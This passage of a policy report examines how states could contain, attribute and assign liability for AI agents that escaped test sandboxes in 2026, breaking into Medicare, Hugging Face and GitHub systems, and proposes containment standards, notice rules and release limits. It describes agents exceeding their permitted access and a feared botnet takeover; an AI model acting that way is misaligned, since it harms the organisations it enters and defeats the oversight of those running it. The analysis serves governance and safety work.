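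The convention sets no deadline, and help usually takes days or weeks to arrive. In September 1987, Brazilian authorities discovered that people in the city of Goiânia had broken open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Brazil asked for assistance, and foreign specialists joined the response in October.

An AI agreement could copy the register and the central office for requests. But in nuclear assistance, states send help to the country that needs it, and that country directs the work on its own territory. A country harmed by an AI agent may need another state to act within its own borders, under its own laws and sometimes against its own companies.

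The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has about 80 parties, is closer to what is needed. Like the G7's police network, it has round-the-clock contact points. Through these, one country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting country's police prepare a formal request to see it. Preservation can take only hours or days, but the convention's committee found in 2014 that replies to requests for the data itself normally took six to 24 months. A 2022 protocol provides a faster procedure if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. China, India and Russia have not joined the convention.

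The United Nations has a newer convention against cybercrime, open to every country. According to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*, it covers crimes such as illegal access and interference with computer systems, and 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States was not among them. The convention also provides for mutual legal assistance and sharing electronic evidence, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

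The convention has gained signatures faster than ratifications. A Russian prosecution official put the number of signatories at 95 in October 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it, as VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* reports. Vietnam was only the third to ratify, in April. In late September it was still urging other countries to speed up, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026). Even if the fortieth ratification had come then, the convention could not have taken effect before late December.

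| Route | What a state can request | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 assistance convention | Experts and equipment after a nuclear accident | Days or weeks |
| Budapest Convention, contact points | Preservation of data | Hours or days |
| Budapest Convention, formal request | The data itself | Six to 24 months |
| UN cybercrime convention | Preservation, evidence and legal assistance | No record yet |
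| Computer emergency response teams and cloud providers | Voluntary suspension of an account or server | Often hours |

The cybercrime treaties have two weaknesses as tools for containment. They are designed to help police collect evidence, so a state can comply with a request to preserve a server's data and still leave the agent running on it. They also apply only to crimes, which generally require a person to have acted intentionally. If nobody told the agent to break in, the other government could reply that it sees no crime to investigate. The UN's voluntary norms for state behaviour ask governments to respond when another state requests help against attacks from their territory on its critical infrastructure, but the norms are not binding and include no deadline. Voluntary cooperation is therefore the quickest route at present, though it works only as long as nobody objects.

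### A request that would cut off a hospital

Suppose an agent based on an open-weight model has broken into several water companies in country A. A's emergency response team traces the agent to a data centre in country B, where it has rented some servers and taken over others. The same group of servers runs a hospital's patient records, and the provider can't quickly tell which machines are clean. A asks B to suspend the whole group. Harmful agents and essential services are likely to share servers in this way because a few providers run most cloud services, as *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024) points out.

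A has no power to decide. The provider can suspend the agent's rented accounts within an hour, since its contracts almost certainly forbid hacking. It will be much more reluctant to cut off the hospital, a customer that has done nothing wrong. B's response team can usually advise the provider but not give it orders. Depending on B's law, an order could have to come from a judge, a regulator or a minister, and the health ministry would want to be consulted. If this happens at night, the decision may well fall to the provider's manager on duty.

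No treaty specifies who pays. By default, the hospital bears its own losses, and its contract with the provider probably limits any compensation. Under the clearer rule in the nuclear assistance convention, the state that asked for help reimburses the cost of that help unless it was offered free, and normally also protects the helper against damage claims.

A similar rule would divide the bill and also improve the decision about when to suspend the servers. Suppose immediate suspension would cost the hospital $2 million in cancelled treatment and extra staff. Moving its records elsewhere would take six hours, after which suspension would cost almost nothing. If A's water companies are losing $100,000 an hour, waiting costs $600,000, so B should wait. If they are losing $1 million an hour, waiting costs $6 million, so B should suspend the servers at once.

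Without a rule on costs, A and B would each count only their own losses, so either way A would ask for immediate suspension and B would prefer to wait. If A had to reimburse the hospital, it would have good reason to wait when its own losses were small. A poor country might be unable to promise this, so an agreement would need a shared fund. A might later recover the money from whoever was responsible for the agent, but that would take much longer than six hours.

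Money cannot settle the whole question, because a patient could die from the suspension and people could also die from unsafe water. B should move intensive care to a backup before it disconnects anything, unless A can show that its own people are in more immediate danger.

B might refuse because of the hospital, because it doubts A's evidence, or because it suspects that A wants the patient records. A's options would then all be poor. It could block traffic from the data centre, but this would also cut off legitimate services and would work only until the agent moved. It could pressure the provider if the provider does business in A. Or it could break into the servers and stop the agent, but that would violate B's sovereignty and look to B like an attack on a hospital.

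A smaller request would be wiser. A could ask B to suspend the rented accounts, restrict the other servers to the connections the hospital needs, preserve the logs and reconsider in six hours. B could agree to all of this without believing everything A had told it.

### Agreements and exercises before an emergency

A and B could settle most of these points in advance. Their agreement could name an office in each country with the legal power to order a suspension at any hour, and give that office one hour to accept a request, refuse it with reasons or offer something narrower. The agreement could include the rule on costs and a list of services, such as hospitals and emergency calls, that need time to move. Each government would probably have to change its own law first to give its office this power.

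Cloud providers would have to take part because they control the machines. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and companies plan together and agree on how to decide when an incident is serious enough for a joint response. A provider's night staff would then know whose instructions to follow.

The hospital's own preparations may matter as much as the diplomacy. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. If the hospital kept a tested backup with another provider, B could agree within minutes. A backup would also help in a fire or an ordinary power cut, so it is one of the easier measures to justify.

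China has done some domestic planning for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Domestic plans do not set out how to handle requests from abroad, but they would give American and Chinese officials something specific to compare.

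American officials and analysts who practised for such a crisis found their country poorly prepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

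If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first days could therefore destroy the cooperation it needed. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised, and an agreement could start with those.

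They also thought the US government had little ability to shut down particular systems and no detailed plan for doing so. These are the impressions of invited players in a fictional crisis, and nobody represented China, so we can't tell from the exercises whether Beijing would have helped. But players need no preparation and an exercise takes an afternoon, so two governments could easily run one together. The American team would ask for a suspension, and the Chinese team would have to decide what to do about the hospital.

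An exercise is much less useful if nobody acts on its results. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues) advises organisations to record what they learn from testing a plan and to keep updating it. Governments could also go beyond discussion by having a provider in one country suspend a harmless test server at another country's request. This would show whether the office on duty actually had the authority the agreement gave it.

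### How governments could abuse shutdown powers

A government could use a power to switch off computers in an emergency to silence people. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days during the protests of 2011. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government could claim that a dangerous agent was running on an exiled newspaper's server and ask the host country to suspend the server. Human rights groups have a similar worry about the UN cybercrime convention, because it lets governments seek electronic evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and some countries punish criticism that severely.

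Players in two of Smith and colleagues' exercises raised civil rights and security concerns about building shutdown switches into many connected products. Anyone who gained control of such a switch, including an AI agent, could use it to attack the systems it was meant to protect.

These objections are strong against broad powers to divide or shut down national networks, but much weaker against requests to suspend particular servers. An agreement could require the requesting state to identify the machines and show technical evidence that an agent is running on them. The suspension could end after 72 hours unless a court in the host country extended it, so judges would review the order without delaying it. The host country could refuse a request that looked political, and both governments would have to publish how many requests they made and received. A government could still lie about the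 evidence, but it would have to deceive officials in the host country as well as its own.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with relatively little political difficulty. This is plausible for a developer's own kill switch but much less so for an automatic system that divides a national network. He also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect everything by default. That is sensible for a test environment, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. In the shared data centre, however, this default would let an attacker cut off the hospital by tampering with the breaker, so a person should have to approve any disconnection that affects patients.

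## Who answers when an agent breaches a foreign system

When an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, that government has to pay for an investigation and perhaps repair damage. It may want to prosecute the company that ran the agent, or claim compensation from the country where the company is based, but existing law makes both difficult. After the Medicare breach, Stone (2026) asked in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* what OpenAI owed the officials who had to deal with the result. Australia could also ask what the United States owes it.

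### When a company's act counts as its government's

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. This is still true when the act involves AI, as the journal Alternatives Humanitaires notes.

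A private company's conduct is attributable to a state in only a few situations:

- The law gives the company governmental powers, as with private prison guards (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

A state isn't responsible for a company's actions just because the company is based there and pays tax there. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The Americans had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because the Americans had not had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

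The Medicare breach fits none of these situations. OpenAI was running its own evaluation, nothing public suggests that the US government asked for it or knew about it, and the government has not endorsed what the agent did. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written before the 2026 breaches, concluded that agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state". This is right for most companies' agents, but not for agents that a state runs itself.

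Britain did so in July. AISI is part of a government department, so its conduct counts as Britain's under Article 4, and under Article 7 this holds even if an official exceeds their authority. A foreign government would also have to show that Britain had breached an international obligation. Britain has argued since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids one state from entering another's computers, though France disagrees. On Britain's view, its agents may not have broken international law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract perhaps the most immediate legal problem for AISI's tests, since GitHub reportedly confirmed a violation of its terms.

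### Due diligence

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act, whoever did the damage. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had warned nobody. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect* quotes the Court's rule that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court let Britain use circumstantial evidence to show that Albania knew, though the mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself. It awarded Britain about £844,000, which Albania settled only in the 1990s.

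Lawyers call this duty due diligence. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* describes it as an obligation of conduct, not of prevention. A government that takes reasonable steps therefore complies even if those steps fail.

In 2015 experts from 20 governments agreed at the UN that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" in cyberspace. The General Assembly asked all members to be guided by this norm, one of 11, but it is voluntary. In 2021 a later group of experts said that a government that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. The group did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks.

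States disagree about whether there is also a binding duty of due diligence. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among those that say there is. Switzerland considers due diligence part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, and applies it to cyberspace. Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit. Australia, the injured state in the Medicare case, endorsed the duty in 2020. The United States has never clearly accepted the duty and might deny that it exists.

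In a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel argues against making due diligence a binding rule in cyberspace. It reasons that due diligence has developed largely in environmental law, where a government usually has some control over the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private. This is a good argument when the attacker is a criminal on a rented server, but it applies poorly to frontier AI, because a handful of companies run the most capable models in very large data centres that a government could license and inspect much as it does power plants.

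Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that states can have protective duties without a special cyber rule, because international law contains a patchwork of them. One example outside computing is the Trail Smelter case, in which an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. Their approach is sensible, but a victim would have to find a duty that fits its particular harm, and unauthorised reading of health statistics is very different from fume damage to farmland.

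Most accounts of cyber due diligence require roughly the five conditions below. The answers are the author's interpretation.

| Condition | Medicare on 18 June | If somebody had warned Washington in August |
|---|---|---|
| The act violated the victim state's rights | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The consequences were serious | Probably not | Probably not |
| The act came from the other state's territory | Probably | Probably |
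| That state knew, or should have known | No sign that it did | Yes |
| It failed to take reasonable steps | It had nothing specific to act on | Depends on its response |

A warning in August would have come too late to stop the break-in, but US officials could still have told Australia about it and told OpenAI to preserve its records and search for other victims. Costa Rica, which considers the duty binding and applies it to private actors too, lists notifying the victim state as an example of diligent behaviour. A government that heard from OpenAI and kept quiet would have been in much the same position as Albania, though with far less at stake.

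The New South Wales hack is a harder case because the United States may have had warning. OpenAI reported the hack around the start of October, after Australia had announced the Medicare breach on 24 September. If the hack also happened after that date, the US government already knew that OpenAI's agents had been entering Australian government systems, and Australia could argue that it should have acted. The US could reply that it knew about the general problem but not this intrusion, and that six companies had signed the White House accord on 29 September. That reply would be reasonable in October 2026 but much weaker after another year of break-ins, because the accord is voluntary.

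International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, meaning that the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Just Security raised the concern that agents' actions might be too unpredictable for states to be responsible for them. But now that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, governments can foresee that agents will enter more systems, even if nobody can predict which one will be next.

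### Intent in criminal law

Prosecuting the company would not require Australia to prove anything about the US government. It would still be difficult, because most laws against unauthorised access were written for people who act knowingly, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

The most relevant Australian offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent, so a prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it acted with intention or knowledge. Australian federal law allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated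 an offence. To use this rule against OpenAI, prosecutors would probably need its internal documents. They could start from the company's admission, reported in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), that the agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, though this suggests carelessness more than intention.

British law has a similar problem. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. Section 3 includes recklessness, and it covers "causing an act to be done", which might include running an agent. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that the recklessness concerns the harm an intentional act may do. Section 3 therefore does not seem to cover staff who did not know their agent would attack anyone.

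Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that prosecutors could use a provision of the Act that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws with safeguards off and some internet access.

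The argument is stronger for Hugging Face than for Medicare, where the task was research. Even for Hugging Face, prosecutors would have to prove that the access was intentional. Two cases that Ballard Spahr cites would help them only a little. In 1991 a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, the student who released a self-copying program in 1988, although he had not meant to cause damage. But he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update that unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately. No court has yet applied the Act to a frontier model.

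Recklessness may become easier to prove as companies learn more about their agents. OpenAI staff had seen agents get online without permission more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. A company that keeps running similar agents after many break-ins will struggle to argue that it could not have known about the risk.

Australia is considering a new offence that may avoid the problem. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" proposal, under which a company would commit a crime if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". When journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken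 the law, Albanese did not answer directly. A new offence would almost certainly not apply to what happened in June. It would also be difficult to enforce abroad, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. An agreement could help by having its members create the same offence.

A claim for damages avoids most of the argument about intent. HSF Kramer expects courts to apply ordinary principles of duty, breach and causation, but courts have not yet decided whether a company is liable for its agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that both developers and deployers could be liable. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both. So far, the victims have shown little interest in suing. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue, according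 to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

### Accidents that look like attacks

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. An escaped AI agent could easily cause the same confusion, and might work faster and enter far more systems than the three hackers did.

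A government that retaliates against the wrong state breaks international law itself, even if it acted in good faith. The Articles allow countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make another state comply with its obligations, only against a state that is actually responsible.

The opposite mistake is to accept a false excuse. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that looked like ordinary criminal ransomware and caused billions of dollars of damage around the world. After the events of 2026, a state that wanted to hide an attack could blame a badly configured test, and the excuse would be quite convincing because several companies have made that error.

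Prompt notice makes both errors less likely. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that officials think there is an 80% chance that an intrusion from a rival's servers is deliberate. They expect the rival to send a prompt notice after 90% of accidents and a false one after 10% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the probability of an attack falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If none arrives, it rises to about 97%. Once honest governments routinely send notices, the absence of one becomes suspicious. An honest government could then be wrongly suspected, because a developer may not learn of a break-in for weeks, as happened with OpenAI in the Medicare case.

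The benefit also depends on false notices being rare. If the rival sent one after half of its attacks, a genuine-looking notice would lower the probability only to about 69%.

A notice is harder to fake if it includes evidence such as the task the agent was given, the model version, a record of the agent's commands and the time when the company stopped it. The victim can compare the commands and times with its own server logs. A forger who had not carried out the intrusion would have to match logs it might never have seen, but a state disguising its own attack would already know what it had done. Investigators could also check whether the same agent had attacked unrelated targets. An agent in a badly contained test might do this, while a spy would have less reason to.

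None of this could rule out that someone had secretly instructed the agent, or that an intelligence agency had received a copy of the stolen data. Logs also cannot establish what an agent "knew". According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI cannot yet tell when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, even though AISI ran the test. A foreign ministry with only some of the logs would find this even harder to determine. Notice with evidence can therefore give a government good reason to wait and ask questions, but it cannot show that the intrusion was innocent.

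### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that the state was negligent or intended harm. A launching state is any state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so a government can be liable for a private company's rocket. It can escape liability mainly by showing that the victim contributed to the damage through gross negligence or with intent to cause damage. For collisions in space, the victim must prove fault.

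On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada and the United States spent months searching for the debris. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it of the re-entry and had not answered its questions about the satellite promptly or fully.

The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. In January 1979 it claimed roughly C$6 million, for the costs it would not otherwise have incurred. The two governments settled in April 1981, more than three years after the accident, for C$3 million, which was about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. This is the only formal claim any state has made under the convention, so it is weak evidence of how well the rules work. But during the Cold War, a superpower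 did pay a smaller country for an accident with a secret military satellite.

The case also exposed a gap in the definition of damage, which covers death, injury, harm to health and damage to property. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and it was debatable whether debris in an almost empty wilderness counted as damage to property. Most of Canada's costs came from finding and removing the debris. The Medicare breach is similar, since the main known cost to Australia was probably the investigation.

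### A similar rule for AI agents

Under an AI version of the rule, the United States would owe Australia compensation for the Medicare breach even if nobody had been careless, and could then recover the money from OpenAI. There is a good case for this. The home state gains jobs and tax from its AI companies, and it is the only government that can easily inspect them. The victim may be unable to prove negligence because the developer holds the records. Liability would also give the home state a financial reason to insist on better sandboxes and to require insurance, as the United States already does for private rocket launches. And a victim would have less reason to accuse anyone of an attack if it could recover its costs without doing so.

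The case against this approach is also substantial. Satellites are fairly few and governments track them, whereas an agent's route through rented servers may be impossible to reconstruct. The Space Liability Convention has no upper limit on compensation, which the United States and China would be unlikely to accept for software. Victims might take less care of their own systems if they expected compensation. It is also unclear which country would count as the launching state for an open-weight model. If it were the developer's home country, China would have to pay for damage that someone in Brazil caused with GLM-5.2.

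Liability could also discourage developers from reporting break-ins. Suppose a break-in causes $5 million of damage, and the victim has a 20% chance of tracing it without the developer's help. If the home state passes the bill on to the developer, a developer that reports the break-in pays $5 million, while one that keeps quiet pays $1 million on average. For concealment to cost more than reporting, a developer caught concealing a break-in would have to pay more than five times the damage. In general, the multiple must exceed one divided by the chance of detection. If developers that reported promptly paid only half the damage, a multiple above 2.5 would be enough.

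A narrower rule would meet most of these objections. It could cover only the documented costs of investigation and repair, up to a fixed limit, and make the state where the operator ran the agent responsible for payment. For an open-weight model, this would usually be the user's country rather than the developer's. The 1963 Vienna Convention set up a comparable system for the nuclear industry. It makes a plant's operator liable even without fault, allows a limit on the amount and requires insurance. For AI too, it would be more natural for the operator to pay first, and for the state to pay only if the operator could not.

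Even this might be too much for the United States or China at first. Willing countries could start with a smaller promise to pay a victim's costs if they learned of a break-in and failed to warn the victim. This would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had told the US government about the break-in.

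## Agreements on testing, release and pace

Liability rules determine who pays after a break-in. Governments could also agree on precautions, such as a common standard for sandboxes or a limit on the size of models anyone may train. These options differ most in what a government loses if it complies and a rival does not. A country benefits from isolating its own hacking tests whatever others do, but it could fall behind if it stops training better models.

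| Agreement | The promise | Loss if the other side cheats | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment standards | Developers isolate risky tests | Almost none | Mainly companies' own practices |
| Testing before release | Governments compare methods or results | Some secrets about testing | British and American joint tests; a US–China exchange of methods that Bessent expects |
| Restricted release | Trusted defenders get the best hacking models first | Sales and influence | Decisions by OpenAI and the US government |
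| Human involvement in military decisions | AI alone starts no major operation | Speed in a war | A spoken understanding between Trump and Xi |
| Limits on pace | Slower training or research | Possibly the lead in AI | Proposals |

### Containment standards for tests

Several of the 2026 break-ins began with a badly configured test, so the tests are a sensible place to start. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how people then run them, which is where the Hugging Face failure occurred. A common standard could be short:

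- Agents have no internet connection by default, and testers provide local copies of any tools they need.
- Fictional targets have names and addresses that cannot belong to anyone.
- An outsider checks the sandbox before anyone turns a model's safeguards off.
- The run stops automatically when an agent reaches an outside system.
- A named person is on duty, and cannot restart a stopped run alone.

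The first rule would have let AISI give its agents tools without connecting them to GitHub. The second would have protected the company that happened to have the same name as Claude Opus 4.7's invented target. Following it would take almost no effort, because internet engineers reserved addresses ending in ".test" for testing in 1999. The last two rules address OpenAI's decisions to let a suspicious run continue in June and to resume testing in July.

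AI security institutes could write the standard, and each government could then require developers, and contractors such as Irregular, to follow it. An international version would prevent companies from moving their riskiest tests to countries with looser rules. Governments would also need little trust in each other to agree to it, since none of them gains when its own companies' agents escape.

A model that is good enough at hacking may get out of any sandbox. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw on their way to Hugging Face, and no checklist can cover a flaw that nobody knows about. But OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet by 8 July and began running commands at Hugging Face on 11 July, so an automatic stop would have had three days to work. The standard should therefore assume that containment will sometimes fail and put as much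 effort into detecting escapes as into preventing them.

### Testing before release

Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing methods, which would be the least demanding form of cooperation on testing. The two governments could also exchange results, or examine a model together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

The US and China would first need to agree on basic terms. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to do this for terms such as "frontier model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Without a shared definition, either government could promise to test every frontier model and then exempt its own newest model by deciding that it isn't one.

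Both governments have reason to want such tests, because criminals can use either country's models to attack either country's banks. In May, Bessent described a planned protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The Kimi K3 assessment is an example of what outside testers can find. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which a Chinese regulator would presumably also want to know.

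That assessment came out only four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. This left very little time to fix any problems, and nobody can fix them after the weights are published. An agreement could give testers a fixed period, perhaps a month, before a developer publishes weights. The period could be shorter for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the company can still correct mistakes after release.

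American officials might object that sharing a good hacking test would show a rival which attacks work, and that a developer with a copy of the tasks could train its model to pass them. These are good reasons to keep the tasks private. The two sides could still compare how they choose tasks, how many attempts they allow and whether they switch safeguards off, and exchange short summaries of the results.

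Release is also rather late to start testing. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. The duty to test should begin when a developer starts using a model internally with tools and an internet connection. Because more hacking tests would give models more chances to escape, containment standards should come first.

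### Restricted release and allied defenders

A developer can release a model with dangerous hacking skills to people who repair software before releasing it to everyone else. The US government has already pushed companies in this direction. According to Fortune (2026), after the June order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had concluded that its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

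In September, OpenAI set its own restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, which it says was its first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It released the model to selected organisations first and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access over time.

An agreement among allies would make such arrangements predictable. Developers would restrict the riskiest abilities, and governments would agree on which defenders in each country could use them, such as emergency response teams, power companies and the maintainers of widely used software. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimates, defenders would have roughly that long to find and repair flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. The delay helps only if defenders use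 it to make repairs. In May the US Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to repair serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed, and it planned to move on to smaller banks. This effort did not cover small-town hospitals, in the US or abroad.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue for including allies. They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, yet when the June order took effect, companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access. Such a guarantee might include a month's notice and continued service for hospitals and power grids while officials resolve a dispute.

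They do not expect guarantees to be enough, so they also want these countries to run models on their own computers, pool resources with their neighbours, train specialists and keep open-weight models as a backup. The need for a backup complicates restricted release, because an ally that cannot rely on American models has good reason to welcome models that nobody can restrict, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Restricting release in a way that treats allies badly could therefore make the restricted abilities spread faster.

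The need for access to Astra is not yet desperate. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software, default passwords and exposed services. A power company that fixes these without Astra is probably safer than one that has Astra but leaves them unfixed. Promptly telling countries outside the agreement about repairs would give them much of the benefit that access to the model could.

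China is unlikely to join this kind of arrangement soon. Its leading developers publish their models' weights, so to restrict release they would have to give up a large part of their business strategy, while American companies would only have to sell more selectively. Restricted release also limits only customers, so it doesn't address agents that escape from a developer's own tests.

### Human involvement in military decisions

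On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

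The new understanding has a narrower but firmer precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this the same day. The new understanding would extend this principle to all major operations, if China describes it the same way.

Such pledges are easier to keep than they may seem, because no leader wants a machine to start a war. The temptation to hand decisions to AI comes from its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He agrees with the understanding but warns that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. When the American analysts' chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's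 cargo, a person caught the mistake, but only after forces had begun preparing to board.

The understanding as reported would restrain very little of what states do with hacking agents. In the espionage campaign of 2025, people stepped in at only a few points, but that would arguably satisfy a promise that humans be "involved". A campaign of theft also might not count as a "major military action".

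A written version could be more useful if it listed particular acts. The two governments might promise that no AI agent will enter nuclear command systems, and that a named officer will approve any operation against a power grid or hospital. An outsider could hardly check who approved an operation. But a list would give commanders on both sides the same rules to train with, and if an agent did enter a nuclear command system, the government responsible would have a strong reason to call at once and explain.

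### Proposals to slow the frontier

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not say when these tools should be used, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause.

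The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second is that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents the second reason as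 a worry and gives no calculation for it.

He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks do with some supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support, probably in part because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

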